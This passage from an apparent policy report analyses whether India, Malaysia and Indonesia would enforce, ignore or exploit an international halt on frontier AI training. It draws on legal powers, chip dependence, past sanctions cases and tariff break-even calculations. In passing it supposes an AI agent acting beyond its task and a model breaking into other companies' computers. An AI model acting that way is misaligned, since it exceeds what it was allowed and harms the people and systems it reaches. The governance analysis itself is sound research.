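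Section 69 of the same Act goes further and lets the government order a company to help it monitor or decrypt information in any computer, for reasons that include India's security and its "friendly relations with foreign States". Officials could use this power to check what a tenant was training, if they had enough specialists to interpret what they found.

Stopping the machines is legally harder. Section 70B also lets CERT-In give directions to data centres and take emergency measures in response to cyber incidents. The IT ministry sources said in September that an AI agent acting beyond its task counts as a cyber incident, that companies already have to report such cases, and that the government was tightening the requirements for the reports' deadline and content. If a model in Mumbai broke into other companies' computers, CERT-In would therefore have a reasonable basis for ordering the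 operator to switch it off, but it would have a weaker basis for stopping a training run that had not yet harmed anyone.

The Disaster Management Act 2005 gives the government its broadest emergency powers. In March 2020 the government used it to close most workplaces with four hours' notice. The Act defines a disaster by the death, suffering or damage it causes, so a data-centre company could argue that a half-trained model does not qualify because it has not yet caused any. But India had recorded only about ten covid deaths when the lockdown began, and the courts let it continue. A government that believed the danger was real could probably use the Act within a day and defend the decision in court afterwards.

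Electricity law is less useful. The Electricity Act 2003 lets regulators restrict consumption to keep supply efficient and fairly distributed, a power much better suited to an electricity shortage than to a halt. State governments also own most of the distribution companies, so the central government would have to persuade a state such as Andhra Pradesh to cut off its biggest investor, Google, which it worked hard to attract. The telecoms law of 2023 lets officials suspend network services in an emergency, and Indian authorities often shut down the internet during unrest. If they cut a data centre's connection, a training run could continue, but a remote tenant could no longer control it or copy out the result.

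If the Security Council mandated a halt, the government could issue orders under its 1947 statute without waiting for parliament. It has no equivalent law for carrying out a request from the United States, so ministers would have to declare an emergency of their own. They would be reluctant to do that if officials were still telling reporters that India had nothing to pause.

### Independent capacity and American chips

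India wants AI that foreign governments and companies cannot switch off. The IndiaAI Mission supports 20 proposals for domestic models, including Sarvam's and those of BharatGen, a government-backed project for Indian languages. Kumari writes that some AI companies have restricted access to some of their models in India, and that the investor Aakrit Vaish expected this to push Indian start-ups towards open-source models. The Nayara case gave people outside the AI industry the same reason to avoid relying on foreign suppliers.

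But the programme for independence relies on American chip designs. The mission's providers offer chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. India has no domestic replacement, and the chip factory that Tata is building in Gujarat will use a much older manufacturing process than advanced AI chips require. India is also less able than Malaysia to turn to Huawei, which it has kept out of its 5G networks on security grounds. In February 2026 India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment, and promised to cooperate on export controls.

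If a halt also bound Indian firms, companies would probably give more weight to their dependence on the United States, and the government to its wish for independence. Reliance, Tata and Yotta will all need American chips or customers for years, so they have reasons to stop if Washington asks, even without an Indian order. Ministers would be thinking about China, because if Chinese developers carried on, telling Sarvam to stop would hold India back while the neighbour it fought in 2020 moved further ahead. The government would more likely let American companies close their sites but refuse to apply the halt to Indian companies.

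If China had joined the halt, that objection would disappear, and the level of the limit would matter most. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not affect any known Indian project, so India could agree to it with almost no harm to its developers. At 10²⁴, Sarvam would have to give up its trillion-parameter model or ask American and Chinese inspectors for an exception that the draft treaty does not offer. India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would find those terms very hard to accept.

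The threat of losing chip supplies might not change India's position quickly, because the 4,096 H100s granted to Sarvam are already in the country and could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The company that owns them would be in a harder position than the ministry. Yotta, for example, supplies chips to the IndiaAI Mission and both buys from and sells to Nvidia. Washington could ask it to stop while New Delhi asked it to continue. With some $2 billion committed to Nvidia's chips, Yotta would probably want a written order from its own government before it defied the Americans.

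## How the three governments treated earlier US-led restrictions

In 2025 the United States wanted Indian oil refiners to stop buying from Russia's two largest oil producers, and the Indian government told them neither to stop nor to continue. Yotta would be in the same position in a halt. Malaysia and Indonesia have faced American demands over Iranian oil, Russian fighter jets and parts for nuclear centrifuges. None of these cases involved AI, but in each one the United States wanted help with a restriction that the other government had not chosen.

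### India and Russian oil

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied less than 1 per cent of India's crude oil. After Western buyers withdrew and Russia cut its prices, its share rose to nearly 40 per cent, according to NDTV's *India's Russian Oil Imports Fall By A Third*. At first, these purchases did not defy Western restrictions. From December 2022 the United States and its allies barred their own shippers and insurers from handling Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel, but they wanted India to keep buying below that price to avoid a global shortage. India also had no legal duty to stop. It says it follows only UN sanctions, and Russia can veto any Security Council sanctions against itself.

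In August 2025, Trump put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods, on top of an earlier 25 per cent, as a penalty for buying Russian oil. India's foreign ministry called this unfair and pointed out that the United States and the European Union still traded with Russia. Russia's share of Indian oil imports had peaked at 44.4 per cent in June. It was 33.5 per cent in October and 36.6 per cent in November, according to The Federal's *After November surge, India’s Russian oil imports set to ease but persist* (2025). Refiners also bought more American crude, whose share of imports rose from an earlier average of 4.9 per cent to 11.8 per cent in October. The tariff may have had some effect, but Russia remained the largest supplier.

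Counting only the oil discount and the US tariff, India was losing money by buying Russian oil. Refiners were getting a discount of about $2 a barrel, which on 1.68 million barrels a day saved them about $1.2 billion a year. The United States bought about $87 billion of Indian goods in 2024, and the penalty tariff applied to more than half of them. But refiners kept the savings, while exporters of clothes, jewellery and shrimp bore the losses. India would also have had trouble replacing a third of its oil without driving up the world price, and The Federal adds that India's leaders did not want to be seen giving in to the United States.

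The next measure, US sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, took effect on 21 November 2025. The two companies together supplied about 60 per cent of India's Russian oil. The sanctions put the refiners themselves at risk, because a foreign company that deals with a sanctioned firm can lose the ability to make payments in dollars. Several refiners stopped buying, and India's imports of Russian oil fell by 38 per cent in a month, to a three-year low (Mathur, 2025, *Import of Russian oil hits 3-year low in Dec*). They did so even though Russia had more than doubled its discount, to over $5 a barrel. The Indian government does not seem to have ordered the cuts. An executive at a state-owned refinery said there was "no government directive" on Russian oil (Mathur, 2025, *India's crude oil loadings from Russia dip, but robust in December*).

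Even so, Rosneft still supplied more than half of the Russian oil that reached India that December. Nayara, a refiner Rosneft partly owns, kept buying because EU sanctions had already driven away most of its other suppliers. Reliance, the largest buyer, reportedly obtained a one-month concession from Washington. State-owned refiners buy through traders, so they don't deal directly with the sanctioned producer.

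The figures below are mostly estimates by Kpler, a firm that tracks tankers. Those for February and March 2026 come from a Bloomberg report that UA.NEWS relayed in *India has cut back on Russian oil purchases* (2026).

| Month | Russian crude reaching India, million barrels a day | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.83 | Refiners stocked up before the sanctions |
| December 2025 | 1.14 | Sanctions in force |
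| February 2026 | About 1.05 | Trump lifted the penalty tariff |
| March 2026 | Over 2 | War closed the Strait of Hormuz |
| July 2026 | 2.8 | Highest level of the year |
| November 2026 | 1.65 | Gulf oil returned and Russian discounts shrank |

Trump dropped the penalty in February 2026 as part of a trade deal, saying that India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil. At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran, shipments from the Gulf collapsed, and India bought more Russian oil than ever. Not all of these purchases defied Washington, which temporarily waived its sanctions on Russian cargoes already at sea.

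India's purchases of Russian oil are back almost exactly at the 2025 average of 1.68 million barrels a day. Russia's share in November was 35 per cent, hardly lower than a year earlier, according to TASS's *Oil supplies from Russia to India reach 1.75 mln barrels per day* (2026). Business Standard's *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude oil sourcing* attributes the fall since July to freight costs, smaller discounts and the return of Gulf supplies, and does not list American pressure as a cause. Reliance is again buying nearly 500,000 barrels a day from Russia, according to NDTV Profit's *Russian Oil Imports Slide As West Asia Supplies Recover*. That is about the size of its old contract with Rosneft.

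India gave in more completely over Iranian oil than over Russian oil. In May 2018, after Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, India's foreign minister said the country recognised only UN sanctions. Iran was then supplying about a tenth of India's oil. A year later the United States ended its exemptions for some buyers, and India's purchases fell to almost nothing. Those sanctions covered all Iranian crude, whereas the 2025 sanctions named two Russian companies and left refiners free to buy from other Russian suppliers. Kpler analyst Sumit Ritolia said repeatedly in late 2025 that Russian oil would keep flowing to India unless the United States punished purchases more broadly.

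### Iranian oil off the coast of Johor

Malaysia has the same official policy as India and has stuck to it for longer. About 70 kilometres off Johor, tankers transfer Iranian crude to other ships, which hides the oil's origin before it goes on to China. The US government wants Malaysia to stop these transfers. In May 2024, after a senior US Treasury official visited Kuala Lumpur to complain, Malaysia's home minister said the country recognised only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, but they do not ban sales of crude oil, so Malaysia did not have to change its position.

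Chinese customs recorded imports of about 1.4 million barrels of oil a day from Malaysia in 2024, more than twice what Malaysia produces. Much of the difference is probably Iranian oil. United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group that wants stricter sanctions enforcement, used satellite images to count 42 oil transfers near Malaysian waters in the first weeks of the 2026 war, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia says Iranian oil transfers near its waters exploit a maritime loophole* (2026).

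The head of Malaysia's maritime agency told Associated Press that the ships choose places beyond radar coverage and outside territorial waters to exploit "jurisdictional gaps". Distance explains only part of the lack of enforcement, because the area lies inside Malaysia's exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state may act against pollution. On 30 January 2026 a patrol boat also caught two sanctioned tankers transferring oil 24 nautical miles off Penang, twice the limit of territorial waters.

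The agency detained the crews and announced that it was seizing the cargo. Within days it released both ships for a bond of $76,000, the maximum penalty for an unauthorised transfer, according to The Maritime Executive's *Malaysia Lets Tankers in Iran-China STS Oil Transfer Off with a Fine* (2026). One ship still carried oil worth $129 million, so the bond was about 0.06 per cent of the cargo's value. Malaysia enforced its own shipping rules but not the US sanctions.

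Washington has since targeted the companies that provide the tankers with fuel, brokerage and finance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced sanctions on such companies in August, and Kim, in *Iran's shadow fleet*, found the trade still thriving off Johor more than seven months into the war. In November Treasury officials went to Malaysia and Singapore to warn regulators about the risks of not complying. One official said that when they find a "lifeline" for Iran, "it's not going to be a negotiation", as quoted in MarineLink's *US Treasury Urges Singapore, Malaysia of Compliance With Iran Sanctions* (2026). It is too early to tell whether this will work better. Most of the money from the transfers goes to private companies and the Malaysian state earns little, so its inaction looks more like indifference, or reluctance to police for Washington, than an attempt to profit.

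### An Indonesian tanker case and eleven Russian jets

Indonesia has punished the same trade more severely. In July 2023 its maritime security agency caught an Iranian-flagged supertanker, the Arman 114, passing oil to another ship near the Natuna Islands. A court on Batam sentenced the captain in his absence to seven years in prison for polluting the sea and ordered the confiscation of the ship and its oil. A company claiming to own the vessel then contested the confiscation. As in Penang, the authorities relied on domestic law and not on the American sanctions, but Indonesian law allowed a heavier penalty.

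A weapons purchase was a better test of American pressure on Indonesia. In February 2018 the government signed a contract worth about $1.14 billion for eleven Russian Su-35 fighters. A 2017 US law requires sanctions on anyone who makes a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry. Indonesia neither took delivery nor announced a cancellation. In December 2021 the head of its air force said it had reluctantly given up on the jets, and two months later the government ordered French ones. A tight budget may also have contributed, but Indonesia was soon spending far more on the French aircraft.

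In the same year, India signed a larger contract with Russia, worth about $5.4 billion, for S-400 air-defence missiles, and deliveries began in 2021. The United States never imposed the sanctions on India, although it sanctioned Turkey for buying the same missiles. India could count on its value to the United States as a counterweight to China. Indonesia had less reason to expect an exception, and it let its purchase lapse without a public dispute rather than test whether it would get one.

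### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

Malaysia acted most slowly in a case where the UN did require it to act. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who helped to build Pakistan's nuclear weapons, secretly sold the technology to other countries. In 2001 one of his associates, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, ordered parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, a company near Kuala Lumpur. The company made some 25,000 aluminium parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped them to Dubai in a deal worth about $3.5 million. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship on its way to Libya and found some of the parts on board.

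President George W. Bush described the Malaysian factory in a speech in February 2004. The prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, whose son was a major shareholder in Scomi's parent company, denied that Malaysia was involved. The police cleared the company, concluding that it had not known what the parts were for. It had also broken no export law, because Malaysia had none that covered the parts. But the government detained Tahir that May under a security law that allowed detention without trial, and held him for four years.

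Scomi knew the exact dimensions of every part but, according to the police, did not know what the parts were for. A colocation operator in Johor may similarly know little about what its tenants compute.

In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to control exports that could help private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010. The Act created the permit system that the trade ministry applied to AI chips in 2025.

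The resolution set no deadline for new laws and no penalty for delay, so it was not enough by itself to make Malaysia act. American pressure had since grown, partly because US prosecutors had accused a company in Kuala Lumpur of buying American electronics for Iran. Parliament passed the bill days before Prime Minister Najib Razak travelled to Washington for a nuclear security summit and a meeting with President Barack Obama, which suggests that the bill was timed for the summit. Malaysia also had reason to want the law because it wanted American technology companies to invest, and sending sensitive equipment to a country without export controls is risky.

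### India's exemption from the nuclear rules

India has objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because it allows nuclear weapons only in countries that had tested one before 1 January 1967. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, first tested one in 1964. India did not test one until 1974, so the treaty would have required it to do without nuclear weapons permanently while China kept its own. The five recognised powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no deadline.

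An AI halt could prompt a similar objection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese companies could keep running large models they had trained before the agreement, while an Indian company could not train an equivalent. The comparison is not exact, because the leading companies would have to stop training too. But India would still have to use other countries' models or do without, and its officials have been offered similar terms before.

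Punishment did not change India's nuclear policy. After it tested weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, and it lifted most of them by late 2001 without India giving anything up. Washington then tried a bargain. Under terms that the two governments worked out between 2005 and 2008, India

- put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection, and kept the other eight and its weapons sites outside it;
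- continued its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests;
- adopted the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control trade in nuclear goods;
- promised not to spread the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to countries that lacked it.

In return, the Suppliers Group agreed by consensus in September 2008 that its members could sell India fuel and reactors for civilian use, although India had not signed the treaty. The exemption gave India most of the benefits of membership without requiring it to accept the status it had rejected.

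India's civil nuclear deal with the United States is an encouraging precedent for a halt, because India accepted inspectors and other countries' export rules once the terms recognised it as a responsible power. But the talks took more than three years, and the government had to survive a confidence vote after its communist allies withdrew their support. In an emergency, negotiators would have to agree comparable terms within a few days, unless they had done so beforehand.

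### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the United States restricted AI itself, and this time the three governments could not choose whether to comply. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

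Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* (2026). It still complied at once with the binding order, although it had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

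In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The suspension had lasted 19 days, and in its final days some Americans could use the model but no foreigners could.

India was badly exposed because it is Anthropic's second-largest market, the IT company Tata Consultancy Services had just arranged access for 50,000 employees, and some government agencies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their software. Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, reported a senior official as saying that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The head of one Indian security company told them that losing Fable hardly mattered but losing Mythos was a setback. Citing an unnamed source in The Economic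 Times, Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government also asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to look for gaps in the country's AI strategy, and began planning more computing infrastructure under domestic control.

The Malaysian and Indonesian governments do not seem to have responded publicly. They may have had less at stake, or 19 days may have been too short for them to form a position.

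An opinion article, Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, complained that the order treated a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi alike and came from a government that neither answered to. A halt that stopped American users for as long as everyone else would avoid part of that complaint, but not the part about who gave the order. The episode confirms that Washington can, within hours, stop people in all three countries from using an American company's model. It did not affect models that other companies were running or training on chips in Johor or Jakarta.

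### Which pressures changed behaviour

| Case | UN mandate | Benefit of carrying on | Main threat | Ease of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Russian oil, 2025 | None | Discount of $2 to $5 a barrel | Tariffs, then sanctions risk for refiners | High, since tankers unload in Indian ports | Sharp fall, reversed by March |
| India, Iranian oil, 2019 | None | A nearby supplier with easy credit | Sanctions risk for any buyer | High | Purchases stopped |
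| Malaysia, Iranian oil | None on crude | Fees for private companies | Sanctions on those companies | Moderate, mostly by satellite | Few arrests and small penalties |
| Malaysia, export law | From 2004 | Less paperwork for exporters | Damage to relations and investment | Low | A law after six years |
| Indonesia, Russian jets | None | Eleven fighters | Sanctions on the purchase | High | Plan quietly abandoned |
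| India, Russian missiles | None | Air defence against China and Pakistan | The same US law | High | Delivery without sanctions |

India and Malaysia both say that a UN mandate decides whether they enforce a sanction, but India stopped buying Iranian oil without one, and Malaysia took six years to act on one. A mandate probably matters more as a way to justify enforcement to voters, because a minister can say that the country is obeying the Security Council and not Trump.

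Restrictions seem to work much better when they hurt the companies whose behaviour they are meant to change. The August 2025 tariff hurt Indian exporters, who had no say in where refiners bought oil, and Russian imports remained high. The November sanctions put the refiners' own payments at risk, and several stopped buying Russian oil within weeks. Other things also changed that autumn, so the sanctions may not explain the whole difference, but the 2019 case supports the same conclusion. For data centres, this favours measures against an operator or chip owner over measures against a whole country. It also means that a company may comply while its government says nothing.

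Companies have the most to gain from continuing a restricted trade when they have no substitute for it. Indian refiners did not return to Russian oil in December 2025, when the discount doubled but they could still buy from the Gulf. They returned in March 2026 after losing the Gulf's oil, although the US waiver also helped. A Malaysian data-centre operator would also have few replacement tenants if a halt stopped both American and Chinese ones.

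The effect of perceived fairness is harder to separate from that of self-interest. India called the US tariff over its Russian oil purchases unfair and kept buying, but Indian refiners largely complied for a while with the sanctions on Rosneft, which were no fairer. Fairness had more influence on which agreements India would sign. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after 40 years it got an exemption without joining.

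These cases also made the news because somebody resisted. Governments and banks in all three countries comply with many American restrictions without news coverage, so the famous disputes probably make them look less cooperative than they usually are.

### Differences between oil and computing

Oil is much easier to hide than a data centre. A tanker's crew can switch off its tracking signal, change its name and mix its cargo with other oil. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stays in one place and constantly draws about 14 megawatts, which the electricity company measures. It is also in Malaysia, so the government could not blame a jurisdictional gap for failing to inspect it. But a tenant might be able to disguise what the machines were computing more easily than a smuggler could disguise a shipload of crude.

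Partial compliance is worth less in an AI halt than under sanctions. When India cut its Russian oil purchases by 38 per cent, Russia lost some revenue, which is the kind of gradual damage sanctions are meant to cause. A similar cut in training at Malaysian data centres could still leave enough computing power for one company to finish a dangerous model. Training is harder to move than oil, though. Russia can sell China the oil that India refuses, but a developer that loses its machines in Johor needs to find thousands of suitable chips elsewhere.

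The United States announced its sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil a month before they took full effect, and refiners used that month to stock up on oil. Developers given a month's notice of a halt would have the same reason to hurry.

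## What each government would gain or lose by enforcing, ignoring or exploiting a halt

A host government enforcing a halt would order operators to shut down training runs and let inspectors into the buildings. A government ignoring the halt would issue no orders, and existing tenants would carry on. A government exploiting it would go further, for example by approving leases for developers who had lost their machines elsewhere or moving them up the queue for electricity. These acts are a better guide than speeches, because all three governments could express support for AI safety on the first day without giving anything up.

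From outside, a government that can't enforce a halt looks much like one that has decided not to. If a ministry doesn't know who is using a data hall, or has no legal power to close it, the machines will keep running whatever the minister wants. Threats achieve little in that case. An offer of help would be more useful, and the government's response would also show Washington which problem it was dealing with. A minister who wanted to enforce the halt would have good reason to accept technicians and Nvidia's customer records, while one who didn't would probably refuse. The response could be misleading in India, which might turn away American inspectors on principle but send its own.

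Governments could create some of the missing powers beforehand with little effort. When Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, applied in July 2026 to lease land in the Port Klang Free Zone, the zone's offer prohibited it from exporting chips without official approval, The Business Times reports. The company let the offer lapse. A similar clause in data-centre leases could require tenants to stop training when the Malaysian government ordered it, and would protect the operator from a breach-of-contract claim.

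### Investment, electricity and exports

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Companies have not spent most of that money yet and may never spend some of it. American investors accounted for about $15 billion of Malaysia's approvals in all industries over those nine months, but actual American direct investment in Malaysia was only $6.4 billion in the whole of 2025, according to SelectUSA (2026), the US Commerce Department's investment-promotion office. The 18.2 billion ringgit of construction contracts is a better measure than the approvals of what Malaysian companies would lose if work on the sites stopped.

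Idle data centres would also owe money for electricity. In October the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament that data centres would have to pay for the power they had contracted even if they did not use it. In a halt, this would protect the income of Tenaga Nasional, the state-linked utility. The government could waive the charge for halls it had ordered to close, which would compensate operators quickly without money from Washington.

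Malaysia's factories have more to lose from a halt than its data centres. Exports of electrical and electronic goods in October 2026 were 58.5 billion ringgit (about $14 billion) higher than a year earlier, and the trade ministry named AI as one of the reasons, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026). If a halt reduced demand for chips and servers, Malaysia would lose some of these sales whether or not it enforced the halt. This gives it a strong reason to oppose a halt beforehand and to want a short one. But it has much less reason to break a halt once it has begun, because renting out data-centre machines in Johor would not bring back the customers of factories in Penang. A halt that let companies keep running models would harm these factories less.

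For Indonesia, the nearest comparable figure is $10.7 billion over the same nine months, or 12.7 per cent of all investment, in a category made up largely of data centres. Indonesian statistics normally count money already invested, so the gap with Malaysia is probably smaller than it looks. The figures for India are promises by companies, including $32.5 billion from Google and Microsoft combined over four or five years. India has less tax revenue at stake, because foreign cloud companies pay no tax until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres.

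### The rent from 100,000 chips and the cost of a tariff

Suppose that a halt left 100,000 H100-equivalents in a host country that the government could either shut down or leave running. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If customers rented all of them all year, the income would be

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.95 ≈ $2.6 billion.

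EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two other hourly prices from mid-October. The total would be $2.4 billion at the $2.74 price for completed rentals, or $3.1 billion at the $3.53 advertised price. Newer chips rent for more for the same computing power. At $9.52 an hour for a B200, the total would be about $3.7 billion.

Most of this would leave the country, because the chips are imported and their owner is often foreign. There is no good published figure for the share that stays, so the calculation below assumes 10 per cent, or $258 million a year, in taxes, wages, land and electricity. Electricity would account for about $120 million of that, assuming ten US cents per kilowatt-hour for the roughly 140 MW the chips would need, although the utility would spend much of it on fuel.

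The tariffs that Washington proposed on 25 November 2026 suggest a realistic size for the penalty, although they respond to alleged excess manufacturing capacity and have nothing to do with AI. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) puts the rate for Malaysia and Indonesia at up to 18 per cent, or up to 25 per cent if Washington finds their existing commitments unsatisfactory. India would face up to 25 per cent, falling to 17 per cent if it concluded a trade agreement. Satisfying Washington would therefore lower the maximum rate by seven percentage points for Malaysia and Indonesia and by eight for India.

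American importers pay a tariff, but they pass part of the cost on to exporters by demanding lower prices or buying elsewhere. The calculation assumes that exporters in the host country lose an amount equal to half the extra duty on current sales. American imports from Malaysia were $59.7 billion in 2025, including $35.5 billion of computers and electronics, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Trading Partner Portal*. Some of these electronics may escape the extra duty. Johari said the investigation excluded semiconductors at this stage, but the economist Geoffrey Williams warned that the electronics industry was becoming vulnerable, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* (2026). The table therefore has one row for all Malaysian goods and another that excludes the whole computers and electronics category, which is broader than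 semiconductors.

If G is the country's yearly gain from letting the chips run, L is its yearly loss if punished, and C is the yearly compensation it would receive for complying, defection stops paying when the probability of punishment reaches

p = (G − C) / L.

The export figures for Indonesia and India are for 2024. The last column is based on an assumed compensation of $129 million a year, half of the country's gain.

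| Exports to the United States | Extra tariff | Exporters' yearly loss | Break-even probability, no compensation | Break-even probability, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, all goods: $59.7 billion | 7 points | $2.1 billion | 12% | 6% |
| Malaysia, without computers and electronics: $24.2 billion | 7 points | $0.85 billion | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesia, all goods: $28 billion | 7 points | $0.98 billion | 26% | 13% |
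| India, all goods: $87 billion | 8 points | $3.5 billion | 7% | 4% |

On these assumptions, Malaysia's government would do better to shut the machines down if it thought the chance of punishment was one in three. For India, a chance of only about one in fourteen would be enough. But the chips' owner would collect the whole $2.6 billion and pay none of the tariff, so the threat of a tariff would not deter it. Washington would have to threaten the owner with something else, such as the loss of future chips. Indian refiners, similarly, responded to sanctions that endangered their own payments.

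The result for Malaysia depends heavily on the number of chips. Under the high estimate for Chinese tenants, 500,000 H100-equivalents, Malaysia would gain $1.3 billion a year. The break-even probability would rise to 62 per cent with all exports at risk. If electronics were exempt, the gain would exceed the loss, so the tariff could not deter Malaysia. The tariff might also hurt exporters less than assumed, since Malaysia's trade with the United States grew by 39.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 despite additional tariffs, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade surges despite extra tariffs* (2026).

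Growth in exports has the opposite effect, because it gives Washington more to tax. Malaysian exports to the United States in October were 107.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in The Insider's *Экспорт Малайзии вырос на 61% и достиг рекордного уровня* (2026). The table's figure for 2025 is therefore probably too low, though much of the increase may be in electronics, the category most likely to escape the tax.

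### A penalty that arrives after the halt

A new tariff would come far too late to stop a training run. The US government opened the investigations behind the November proposals on 11 March 2026 and took 259 days to propose rates. Public hearings begin on 25 January 2027, and Malaysia expects a final rate by the end of March. The US government uses this slow procedure because the Supreme Court struck down its emergency tariffs in February 2026, as The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains.

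Washington could still punish a host afterwards. In a six-week halt, Malaysia's share of the rent from 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about $30 million, while a year of the higher tariff would cost its exporters between $0.85 billion and $2.1 billion. A 1 to 4 per cent chance of that tariff would therefore be enough for the expected loss to outweigh the rent. This would deter ministers only if they believed that Washington would still care once the danger had passed. That is easier to believe than usual until the final rates are set, because American officials have to choose between 18 and 25 per cent for Malaysia anyway.

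### Who would receive the compensation

Paying a host country to comply looks cheap. If the United States covered Malaysia's whole share of the lost rent, complying would cost Malaysia nothing, even if Washington never punished anyone. Over six weeks, the payment would be the same $30 million for every 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The owners would want about $300 million for the same six weeks. If Washington paid only the government, the finance ministry might be satisfied, but the companies would still have good reason to hide what they were doing. Congress would probably object, though, to paying owners whose main customer is ByteDance. Some owners might not need the money, because their tenants may have to keep paying under long leases, but that could depend on who ordered the halt. A tenant that stopped because of an American order to its headquarters might still owe rent in Johor, whereas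 a Malaysian government order could let it claim that events beyond its control had suspended the lease. Operators with American tenants might therefore prefer that Malaysia not issue an order, while operators with unwilling Chinese tenants would want the protection of a Malaysian order.

Washington could also reward a host by settling on the lower tariff, which would not require Congress to approve any spending. For Malaysian exporters, this would be worth three to eight times Malaysia's share of the rent in the example. But Johari already believes that Malaysia has earned a ceiling of 19 per cent by signing the trade agreement first, so he might not be impressed if Washington offered what he thinks it has already promised.

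No host can calculate its loss without knowing how long the halt will last. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, points out that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal did not specify how safe AI would have to be before development resumed, or who would decide. If a Malaysian operator had an empty data hall, it and its bank would have the same questions.

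Malaysia would lose less by complying if the halt had a fixed end date. Finke considers a time limit easy to verify and well supported by earlier treaties, but he warns that developers confident of its expiry would spend the last part of the halt preparing for a bigger effort. Malaysia could earn money from those preparations without breaking the halt, by building and leasing out data halls for use when training resumed. But more computing power would then be available when the halt ended.

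### Taking in displaced work

Kenanga's analysts think Malaysia could gain from American restrictions on building data centres. A company that couldn't get permission to build in Virginia could build in Johor and train any model it wanted there.

A halt that bound American companies everywhere would remove this advantage, because Google would be breaking the same order in Johor as in Virginia. If the order covered only computing on American soil, the advantage would become very large. Google could move its training runs to its own machines in Malaysia within days, and the halt would do little except relocate the work. An American halt would therefore need to cover American companies' computing abroad, which the United States could require without asking Malaysia.

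An American company could try to escape a worldwide order by moving its headquarters abroad or selling its Malaysian sites to a foreign firm. The US chip rule of November 2026 discourages this, because a company that gave up its American parent would lose its exemption from one of the two licences. Its executives and engineers might also be American citizens, whom Washington can bind wherever they live.

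The displaced work would therefore have to come from developers outside the United States, who would need chips. A host could not rent out machines that belonged to Google or Amazon, and Washington would presumably stop Nvidia from delivering new ones, so the host could offer only chips already in the country under other owners. Most of these chips already have customers, and newcomers would have to outbid those customers.

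This could make defection more profitable than calculated. Even without a halt, rents had risen by 35 per cent for H100s and 120 per cent for B200s since January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If a halt doubled the price of unrestricted computing, Malaysia's break-even probabilities would also double, to about 25 per cent with all exports at risk and 61 per cent excluding electronics. But prices might fall if many developers gave up training, or if the halt made lenders and customers afraid of machines that Washington wanted switched off.

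A government that openly welcomed developers fleeing a halt would have trouble finding anyone to finance their data centres. The November rule, a much milder American measure, has already delayed some financing. After the rule, a banker in Kuala Lumpur who finances data centres told The Straits Times that his institution had put new deals on hold and that clarity might take three to six months. AirTrunk postponed plans to raise $1.5 billion.

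A host that tried to exploit a short halt would also run out of time to build. The record for building a frontier data centre is about four months, and the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt site takes a year, according to Finke. In an emergency halt of a few weeks, a host could do little more than let existing tenants run their machines harder. A halt of several years would give it time to build, but Washington would also have time to impose tariffs, and chips would have begun to wear out.

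### The first day, the first week and 90 days

With the same 100,000 H100-equivalents, a host would earn little from a delay, but a tenant could do a lot with it. The table uses the November price and the efficiency assumed earlier for Johor.

| Delay | Total rent | Host country's assumed share | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $7 million | $0.7 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
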